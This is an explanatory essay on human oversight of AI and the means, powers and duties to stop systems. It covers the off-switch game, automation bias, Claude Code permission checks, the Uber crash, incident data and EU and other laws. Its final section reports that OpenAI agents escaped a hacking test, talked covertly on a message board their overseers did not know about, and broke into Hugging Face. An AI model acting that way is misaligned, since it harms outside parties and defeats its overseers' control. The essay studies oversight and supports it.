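*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model of a robot and a person who can switch it off to examine when a robot whose goal is to serve the person has a reason to leave the switch working. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person, but it is unsure how large U is, or whether it is positive. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch. Comparing the value of waiting with that of the other two options also gives the value of an overseer to an operator.

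A person who always judges correctly allows the action only if U is positive. Waiting is then worth the average of U or 0, whichever is larger in each case, and this can't be less than the value of acting at once or of switching off. Suppose an action gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 50 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

A perfect overseer stops every bad action and no good ones, so the value rises to 0.9 × 10 = 9.

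Real overseers make mistakes. If they stop a share *h* of the bad actions and a share *f* of the good ones, the value is

9 × (1 − *f*) − 5 × (1 − *h*) = 4 + 5*h* − 9*f*.

The overseer improves on acting at once only if 5*h* is greater than 9*f*, so *h* must exceed 1.8 times *f*.

| Overseer | Bad actions stopped (*h*) | Good actions stopped (*f*) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 9.0 |
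| Careful | 80% | 10% | 7.1 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Stops half of all actions at random | 50% | 50% | 2.0 |

The required ratio of *h* to *f* rises as the system gets more reliable. If only 1% of actions are bad and the gains and losses stay the same, *h* must be almost 20 times *f*. An overseer who stopped every bad action would still do more harm than good if they also stopped more than about 5% of the good ones. An operator can lower the required ratio by sending people only the doubtful cases. If 20% of the actions they see are bad, *h* needs to be only 0.8 times *f*.

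An overseer can also turn a good decision into a bad one, as when Waymo's remote assistant wrongly told a car that had stopped for a school bus that the bus had no active signals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. They also calculate what waiting is worth if the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Compared with the robot's best alternative, waiting adds

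σ² × (average responsiveness) − |μ| × (chance of reversal).

Responsiveness is how steeply the person's probability of allowing an action rises with the action's value. A reversal is a decision by the person that goes against the robot's best guess. Waiting for the person to decide is therefore most valuable when the robot is very unsure of the action's value and the person's choices track that value. But designers can't make the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then choose its actions badly.

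The model assumes that the overseer makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls this assumption and the bell curve typically unrealistic, and extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and errors. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, adds that people must also act on their judgement, and may be tempted to keep a risky system because it is useful. To avoid relying on an overseer, Conitzer proposes that developers give an AI the primary goal of being switched off and make the switch reachable only with dangerous abilities. That could work faster than a person, but someone could restart the system with a switch that is harder to reach.

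### Screeners who saw wrong scores

Measuring *h* and *f* in practice requires experiments and field data. Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, based on the risk that the child would later be placed outside the home or reported again. If the placement score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the investigation "mandatory", and a screener who wanted to drop the case needed a supervisor's approval.

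A technical fault made the tool fill in zeros for some of a family's records, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. This was a malfunction, but screeners face the same task whatever makes a score wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions on 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017.

The tool influenced the screeners, but they did not always follow it. Among reports that should have carried the mandatory label, the share they chose to investigate rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards. They investigated 66% of all reports that carried the label, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports whose true score was higher,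 compared with about 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the investigated reports whose scores were too low, but for only 15% of the other investigated reports, which suggests that the screeners had picked the right ones.

De-Arteaga and colleagues give several likely reasons. The screeners heard the call themselves, could look up the original records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. The study couldn't test these reasons separately, because nobody had assigned the errors at random. It also measured errors against the score that a working tool would have shown, not against the family's actual situation, so some of the 57% may have needed a visit anyway.

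### Radiologists who followed wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to favour a machine's advice over evidence against it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested for it with 27 radiologists, who assigned breast X-rays to the standard categories that guide a patient's next steps. The radiologists believed that an AI was suggesting a category for each image. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten images, which built up trust, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

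| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Overall, by calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column weights the results by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%, and only the most experienced group did better, by a small margin. The experiment does not show how often radiologists in a real hospital are misled in this way. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated and that 12 errors in 40 is a high rate.

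*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial AI product with ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI and the same cases with it six weeks later. In the 14 cases where the AI had missed the cancer, the median share of cancers the readers found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. An eye-tracker showed that they also fixed their gaze on those images slightly less often when using AI.

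The readers did not follow the AI's false alarms in the same way. In 14 cancer-free cases that the AI had marked as suspicious, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. The AI reading always came second, so some of this change may reflect readers becoming less willing to call patients back in general. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* quotes the researchers' advice that vendors should focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms. Lowering the threshold so that the AI marks more spots would slow reading, though, which took 34 seconds with four or more marks and 25 seconds with none.

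Wrong advice can hurt while advice as a whole helps. Both mammography studies contained far more AI errors than normal screening would, and *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI and spent more of their time looking at suspicious areas. In a radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants gave an answer before they saw any feedback from the AI and could then change it. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, the feedback helps overall if the AI is right more than about 26% of the time:

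4.8 ÷ (13.4 + 4.8) = 0.26.

Students lost 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, twice as much as the whole group, which raises their break-even point to about 42%.

Having people commit to an answer first may limit the damage, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with the mammography results. Warning them may not be enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians followed incorrect advice on chest X-rays even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) lists other possible safeguards, such as showing the system's confidence level and making users feel accountable for their decisions.

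### Programmers who supervise AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, so the people supervising it have to judge many actions rather than one finished suggestion at a time, as radiologists do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervised the company's programming agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. The agent asked permission for each action by default, but users could let it approve its own. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

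The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newcomers. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is cut off, and the median was about 45 seconds. Anthropic attributes the difference to experienced users watching for trouble instead of checking every step. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show how much trouble they caught. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user had enough help to continue alone. The data come from one company's product, and Claude itself classified the reasons for the interruptions.

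The agent asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more often on harder tasks. These requests can help people notice problems, which is the condition they most often fail to meet. But an agent that is wrong and confident is unlikely to ask.

A direct test gave much worse results. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research firm had 1,053 paid software testers work with Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was replacing permission requests with an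 automated check, which became the default on several of its plans in August 2026. The testers were working on somebody else's code in a test environment, and may have cared less than they would about their own.

In the worked example, setting *h* to 13.6% and *f* to 3% gives a value of 4.41, so even this inattentive checking is slightly better than none. After 50 requests, with *h* at 5%, the value is 3.98, slightly less than with no overseer, and this ignores the time people spend clicking. The calculation is rough because it combines a test with data from ordinary use, and some of the 3% were presumably bad actions.

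Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent presented for approval. Plans come up less often than single commands, and users can compare them with what they wanted. Operators would probably get better oversight by asking overseers for a few considered decisions than for hundreds of small ones.

### Why the results differ

| People | The system's error | Share of errors that people corrected or rejected |
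|---|---|---|
| Child-welfare screeners at work | Wrong "mandatory" label | 43% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Wrong category | 45.5% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | Wrong category | 19.8% |
| UK screening readers | Missed cancer | 39% (71% without AI) |
| Software testers | Dangerous command | 13.6% |

The optimistic and pessimistic findings differ less than they first appear to. The screeners in Pennsylvania, the usual example of successful oversight, still investigated most of the wrongly labelled reports. De-Arteaga and colleagues emphasised that screeners treated wrong labels differently from right ones, while the mammography studies emphasised how much accuracy fell, and the same people can show both effects.

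Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the information people had. A screener who hears a caller describe a hungry child has evidence that the tool never received. A radiologist works from the same image as the AI, and when the AI misses a cancer, it puts no mark on the screen for the radiologist to question. Repetition matters too, since the testers' performance got worse with every batch of harmless requests. The screeners were also making real decisions about children, which none of the experiments could imitate.

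Experience protected Dratsch's radiologists to some extent, but Taib's readers, who were also experienced, still overlooked cancers they had found before. Those readers had practised without the tool, so their results may not hold for later recruits who have never worked without it.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

All these people at least had time to think. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber was developing to drive itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee, whom Uber called the vehicle operator, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but that the software never correctly classified her or predicted her path. *Blind Spot*, an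 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, and the news site Smart Cities Dive supply more of the timing:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg; the car was travelling at about 45 mph |
| 1.5 | It planned to steer around her as if she were standing still |
| 1.2 | It calculated that a collision was imminent |
| About 1 | The employee looked back at the road |
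| 0.2 | The system alerted the employee that the car was slowing down |
| 0.02 | The employee began to steer |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph |

Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in an emergency and relied on the employee to do so. Uber had also switched off the collision warning and automatic emergency brakes that Volvo had built into the car. The employee was looking down at a phone, which was playing a video, according to Fortune (2019).

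The car's stopping distance shows when an override was possible. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 45 mph, or about 20 metres per second, needs roughly 30 + 29 = 59 metres to stop. Herzberg was about 110 metres away when the sensors first detected her. The NTSB concluded that an attentive employee would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it. An alarm 1.2 seconds before impact would have been too late, because the car would have hit her before the driver's foot reached the brake. The actual alarm sounded a second after that.

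The NTSB named the employee's distraction as the probable cause, and an employee who watches a video while supervising a test car bears some of the responsibility. But Uber had assigned the job under conditions that cause attention to lapse. The car drove the same route repeatedly and usually drove it well. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, removing the colleague who might have noticed the phone. The NTSB called the long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and listed as contributing factors Uber's failure to guard against that complacency and its poor supervision of its test drivers.

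The automatic brakes were better suited than the driver to override the system, because they didn't depend on a person's attention or reaction time. Uber later made Volvo's collision warning and automatic brakes available while its own system was driving. It also told investigators that its new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. When harm can follow the first visible sign faster than a person can react, the organization running the system has to automate the emergency stop and give people slower decisions, such as whether the car should be on the road that night.

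### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight the policies require. Second, because the policies rely on that oversight, they make a government's use of a faulty system look acceptable while leaving the faults in place.

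In the welfare office, this might happen as follows. A critic points out that 45% of the flagged applications are correct. The manager replies that a caseworker makes the final decision, so the office buys the model. The caseworkers then confirm nearly every flag. When an applicant loses a home, the office blames the caseworker, and the vendor says that its product only gives advice. Green told the Financial Times that overseers often have tight schedules and many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025), and blaming individual caseworkers does not fix either problem.

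Green would make institutions responsible for oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that any planned human oversight will work. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

One reply is that Green underrates the overseers. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that the faulty scores did less damage because the screeners were free to disagree with them, and that a fully automated process would have passed every error on to a family. Another reply is that weak oversight is still better than none, as with the testers who raised the value from 4 to 4.41.

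Whether the second reply succeeds depends on what the agency would have done without an overseer. If it would have used the model anyway, a caseworker who catches a few errors is an improvement. If it would have rejected the model as too inaccurate, the promise of a caseworker lets the harm begin, and catching a few errors doesn't make up for that. Green is mostly worried about agencies that would have rejected the model, and we can't tell from the Allegheny data how common they are.

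Institutional review can also fail. Three bodies approved Amsterdam's Smart Check before its pilot produced a new bias. Applicants there were protected because the city measured the results and was willing to stop. Green's demand for evidence still holds despite both replies, however, because an agency with good overseers can easily meet it. The agency can plant errors in cases where it knows the right answer and count how many its staff catch, as the research firm did with the testers, provided that no planted error reaches a real applicant.

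### When overrides should lead to a halt

An override corrects one decision and leaves the system free to make the same mistake in the next case. If people catch a share *h* of a system's errors, then for every error they catch they miss, on average,

(1 − *h*) ÷ *h*

others. Suppose the welfare office's caseworkers reject 40% of the wrong flags. Of the 465 applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, they save 186, and 279 still lose their payments. Each successful override therefore points to 1.5 failures that nobody recorded. At the testers' rate of 13.6%, it would point to more than six.

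A manager who looks only at the override rate can easily misread it. The rate depends on how many flags are wrong, but also on how carefully people check them:

override rate = share of flags that are wrong × *h* + share that are right × *f*.

Suppose the caseworkers also reject 5% of the right flags.

| Situation | Wrong flags | *h* | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 45% | 40% | 21% |
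| Fewer applicants make errors, so more flags are wrong | 86% | 40% | 35% |
| The same, but the caseworkers have stopped checking carefully | 86% | 10% | 9% |

In the last row, the flags are much worse than in the first year, yet the override rate has more than halved. A low rate is reassuring only if the office has recently tested its caseworkers with planted errors. Without such a test, the office should respond to a falling rate by checking its caseworkers as well as the model.

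A rising override rate is easier to interpret, especially if the overrides have similar reasons. If several caseworkers independently reject flags on people who have recently moved house, the model probably misreads a change of address. The office could stop acting on those flags and leave the rest of the model running. It should do this after fewer overrides than it would if the reasons varied, because a shared cause will keep producing errors until someone removes it. The office can also use the total number of overrides to estimate how much harm still gets through, and compare that with its limits and the downsides of a halt. If a single override prevents something catastrophic, the office should immediately consider a halt, since it can't count on the next person to be as alert.

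Anthropic's Claude Code already goes back to asking the user for permission if its automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress. Three blocks in a row are good evidence that something is wrong with the task or the agent. The fixed total of 20 is cruder, because a long enough session will reach it even if the agent behaves acceptably. A cumulative-sum chart would allow for the session's length. The rule also hands control to a human reviewer, and reviewers in Anthropic's own test missed most of the dangerous commands. A user who has seen few requests may be more alert than those reviewers were, but for irreversible actions, the agent should stop until the user has reviewed the whole task.

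## Who may stop a system, and who must

A caseworker acting alone can dismiss a wrong flag, but stopping the whole system is a larger decision. It depends on the technical means to stop the system, such as a switch or an administrator's password, the power to order a halt, and a duty to do so. People have the power if a law, a contract or their organisation's rules allow them to order a halt. They have a duty if leaving the system running would break that law, contract or set of rules.

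In the invented welfare office, these might be divided as follows:

| | Has the means? | Has the power? | Has a duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | Yes, it runs the model on its servers | No, its contract obliges it to keep the service running | No |
| Director of the office | Partly, by telling staff to ignore the flags | Yes | Only if a law or policy imposes one |
| Caseworker | Only for single flags | No | No |
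| Applicant whose payment has stopped | No | No | No |

The applicant and the caseworker will probably notice the harm first, and the director may be the last to hear of it. If the director then does nothing, the model can keep running without anyone having broken a rule.

### Perez's four questions

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues that a "kill switch" is useless without rules about its use, and asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping a system:

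- What can people interrupt, and by what technical means?
- Who may interrupt it?
- What evidence justifies doing so?
- Whose knowledge counts when people make or contest the decision?

The answers are simple for an escalator because anyone present may press the stop button, the danger is visible, and a bystander knows enough to act. But people have to know they may press it. Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising its stop buttons for fear of pranks, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider. After the fatal accident near Boston in February 2026, the local authority ran a campaign urging riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

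An oil refinery needs a different arrangement, because an untrained person could cause an explosion by stopping it abruptly. After a fire at a Chevron refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. The welfare office could copy this by letting any caseworker demand a review of the model and requiring a named manager to decide within a day whether to suspend it.

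AI agents are harder to stop because several companies may control parts of one system. An agent consists of a model and a program that turns the model's output into actions. Perez identifies at least six places where someone could intervene: the model, the program's connections to other services, the server running the program, the servers running the model, the processors, and the power supply. Suppose an agent that pays a company's invoices begins to pay the wrong people. The model's developer can stop the model, the company can block the agent's access to its bank account, and a cloud provider can shut down the program's server. If only the developer acts, the program may still carry out payments that the model has already ordered. The company should therefore block the agent's access to the account first, which it can do without stopping the model for anyone else.

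The four questions are a good way to find gaps in an arrangement, but they cover only who may stop a system. Perez discusses the duty to stop one separately, in a survey of existing laws.

### Who stopped the systems in recorded incidents

Perez studied these questions using the AI Incident Database, the public collection of reported harms that Hoffmann also used. The May 2026 edition held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop the coding questions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 independently. Perez settled the models' disagreements by a procedure fixed in advance, and personally decided the disputed cases that involved agentic systems or physical harm. After Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained.

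In 972 of them, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 ended in these ways:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government or agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off built into the system | 32 | 13% |

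Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016, after it began posting racist messages. In 2022 a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in São Paulo's metro.

Perez then asked whether anyone could have stopped the systems that kept running. In 340 of the 972 cases, somebody had a way to stop the system and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. Authority was missing in the case of COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Researchers and defendants challenged its accuracy and racial bias for years, but no institution was responsible for reviewing and suspending it. Technology was missing when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer in 2016, because the car had no system that could recognise the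 danger and stop in time.

The proportions vary greatly with the type of harm and system:

| | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Systems that are not agentic | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a person's decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
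| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Perez counts a system as agentic if it pursues a goal over several steps and acts with little supervision, so driverless cars qualify. Of the 30 agentic systems that lacked the technology, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and six were software agents. The study therefore provides little evidence about the programming and office agents that companies now use.

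The coding was also uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80% of cases, and on whether a stop was feasible in about 60%. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance. It was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second, though it tends to look low when most cases fall into one category. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of five. Nobody measured how reliably the models distinguished missing authority from missing technology.

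One coding rule may have decided the overall result. Perez counted deepfakes and other fabricated media on platforms as cases of missing authority, on the ground that the law lacked a duty to remove them and a remedy that worked across borders. Someone could equally say that the technology was missing, because platforms can't reliably detect such material before it spreads. Authority would lose its majority if 190 of the 506 cases moved to the other column:

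506 − 190 = 316 = 126 + 190.

Fabricated media fall mainly under informational, economic and societal harm, so the rule hardly affects the finding about physical harm.

There are other reasons to treat the 80% figure with caution. The database contains only reported incidents, and when somebody switches off a system before it hurts anyone, it rarely makes the news. Perez did not count a withdrawal after the harm was complete as a stop, but this distinction is hard to apply. When a security robot ran into a small child in a Californian shopping mall, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but this does not count as a stop. Uber's suspension of its tests after the death of Elaine Herzberg does. The incidents also include malfunctions and misuse, so they don't show how often people stop systems that meet their specification.

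The breakdown by type of harm is more useful to the welfare office than the total. The office should first settle who has the authority to stop its model, because the model does economic harm and cannot act without staff, and in such cases the means to stop usually existed. A company that runs delivery robots should first make sure the robots' brakes work.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides the means, duties and powers to stop a system among different parties. It calls the company that supplies a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Its list of high-risk uses includes helping authorities decide who receives or keeps a public benefit, so the welfare office can illustrate how the provisions work together.

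Article 14 requires the provider to build the model so that the office's overseers can interrupt it and halt it in a safe state. Perez points out that the Act does not define a safe state. Article 14 also does not require anyone to use the stop function.

Article 26 requires the office to monitor the model according to the provider's instructions. If the office has reason to think that the model may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow those instructions, it must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority. This duty covers compliant systems and is the closest the Act comes to naming who must stop one. But the office decides whether it has such a reason, and it may lack the information to tell. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen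 in hiring. A software company builds its product on another company's language model and can't get enough technical detail about the model, and the employer who buys the product then struggles to oversee it.

The provider's duty to act is narrower. Under Article 20, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that it has reason to consider non-compliant. If the system meets the requirements but presents a risk, the provider must investigate the cause and inform the authorities, but Article 20 does not require it to withdraw the system. If the office puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it, the office becomes the provider and takes on these duties. The original company must still give the office information and technical access, but may be the only party able to switch the system off.

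Public authorities have powers under Articles 79 and 82. Article 79 applies when an authority investigates a risky system and finds that it breaks the Act. The authority must order the operator to bring the system into compliance, withdraw it or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the operator fails to do so, the authority must itself restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall the system. "Recall" includes disabling a system already in use.

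If the authority finds that the risky system complies, it uses Article 82. In the European Commission's text, the authority must first consult the national body that protects fundamental rights in the field concerned. It then requires the operator to take "all appropriate measures" to remove the risk without undue delay, and it may set a deadline. The provider or other operator must correct every copy of the system that it has made available in the EU. Article 82 sets no 15-day limit and does not expressly allow the authority to act if the operator refuses, though the EU's general market surveillance rules may give it that power. The Commission reviews each national measure and decides whether it was justified. When it upholds a measure against a non-compliant system, every member state must restrict that system, but no such rule exists for compliant systems.

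The weaker procedure makes some sense, since a company that followed the rules deserves a chance to repair its product, but it is harder to justify to the people being harmed. In the welfare example, at 465 wrong flags a month, about 330 more people lose their payments in 15 working days, whether or not the model complies. An authority that uses Article 82 for such a case should therefore set a deadline shorter than 15 working days and ask the office to restore payments in the meantime.

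The articles start to apply at different times:

| Provision | Who acts | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14, stop function | Provider | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Article 20, corrective action | Provider | The same two dates |
| Article 26, suspension of use | Deployer | The same two dates |
| Article 79, risky systems that break the Act | National authority | 2 August 2026 |
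| Article 82, risky systems that comply | National authority | 2 August 2026 |

The EU postponed Article 14, among other requirements, in July 2026. Articles 20 and 26 are in the same chapter, and the Commission's proposed amendments gave all three articles the same dates. According to Perez, Article 82 applies from 2 August 2026. It depends on an evaluation under Article 79, which is in the same section of the Act. National authorities therefore received a power over compliant high-risk systems well before the requirements that define compliance take effect. An authority could argue that a system complies because no requirement applies to it yet, but an operator would probably dispute that in court. Until December 2027, people harmed by such a system will mostly have to rely on other laws, such as data protection and discrimination law.

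The general-purpose models underlying many AI products, such as chatbots, come under separate rules. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. A provider that disobeys can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In August 2026, the EU gained powers to inspect such models and restrict their access to the market, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

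### Laws and guidance elsewhere

Perez compared forty laws, standards, international agreements and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, to be able to stop it, or to obey an order to stop:

| Instrument | Who acts | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Deployers, providers and public authorities | Risk or non-compliance |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body |
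| South Korea, Framework Act on AI (2026) | A minister may order an operator to end a violation | After an investigation |
| Vietnam, Law on AI (2025) | Developers and providers must respond; agencies may require suspension or recall | A serious incident |
| China, rules on generative AI (2023) | Providers must stop illegal content; regulators may suspend the service | Illegal content or a refusal to correct faults |
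| China, rules on human-like AI (2026) | Providers must limit or stop the service; regulators may order a stop | A major security threat or a refusal to correct faults |
| California, AI Transparency Act | The provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours | The customer has disabled the label that identifies AI-made content |

None of these rules assigns anyone to check that the system has really stopped, though a victim would want that. Several also apply only when somebody has broken another rule, so they can't help against a compliant system. Perez puts Article 82 of the AI Act in this group, which seems mistaken, because an authority can use Article 82 only if it has found that the system complies. Article 82 is one of the few provisions anywhere that deals directly with compliant systems that cause harm.

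South Korea's emergency power also covers compliant systems, since it requires danger, not a violation. Any central agency may make a request, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. But the law does not specify which agency should act, so in an emergency each might wait for another. Vietnam's law assigns tasks more clearly, but action under it generally requires a serious incident.

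In the United States, the closest general guidance is NIST's voluntary risk framework. It recommends that organisations be able to deactivate an AI system whose results are "inconsistent with intended use", and that they assign responsibility for doing so. Nobody can enforce this advice unless the welfare office writes it into its contract with the software company.

American agencies can stop some AI under older laws. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. But Perez found no American law written for AI that lets an authority halt a running system. California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents, but do not give the offices that receive the reports any power to intervene. Twelve states have passed laws on companion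 chatbots, and none requires the operator to end a conversation with a user in crisis.

Three bills tried to go further:

- California's SB 1047 would have required developers of large models to be able to shut them down fully, including versions derived from them that they controlled, and to state in advance when they would do so. It also told them to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.
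- California's PAUSE Act would have silenced a companion chatbot after a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. Legislators did not enact it.
- The federal AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut it down. After a defined type of incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order these steps.

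Rep. Ted Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the federal bill before the end of the year, according to an article on his office's website. The bill's list of partial measures is a strength, because an official whose only option was to shut down a model used by millions would hesitate to act. The bill would also require developers to preserve the model and its records, which investigators would need. But it covers only developers above a certain size and computing power, so it would probably not apply to the makers of a welfare model or a hospital alert. Most of the systems that have harmed people while meeting their specifications are of that kind.

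### What developers have promised

The companies that build the most advanced models have published safety policies, but these mainly concern decisions before release. According to Perez, Anthropic's policy commits the company to delay development and deployment "as needed" in two of the three competitive situations the policy considers. Google DeepMind's policy provides for withholding a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI promises to halt development of a model that reaches the policy's "Critical" level of danger until the company has specified suitable safeguards. None of the three policies sets out when the company would stop a model the public is already using.

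Microsoft's general policy on responsible AI requires its developers to describe how they would roll a system back and how long switching off a feature would take. If evidence shows that a system isn't fit for a stated purpose, they must stop advertising it for that purpose, repair it or discontinue it. A voluntary EU code for general-purpose models commits its signatories to withdraw or recall a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable. In both cases, the company itself judges whether the system is unfit or the risks are unacceptable.

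A company may do more than it has promised, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it rolled back GPT-4o without any written commitment to do so. Its conduct in 2026 is a better test, because it stopped work several times at considerable cost.

### OpenAI's pauses and the cancelled release

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, but about 1,200 of them had found a way to exchange messages on a message board that its staff did not know about, and 700 of those joined the attack. The company told Fortune (2026) that it had always monitored its agents closely, but only in the "highest risk workloads".

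| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was developing, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
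| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra |

The pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and extend its monitoring. The company acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that running a model with the monitoring takes about 20% more computing.

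The company also wrote a rule for stopping. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Most operators lack a rule this specific about who must act, when, and what to do if they are unsure. The welfare office could adopt a version with a longer deadline.

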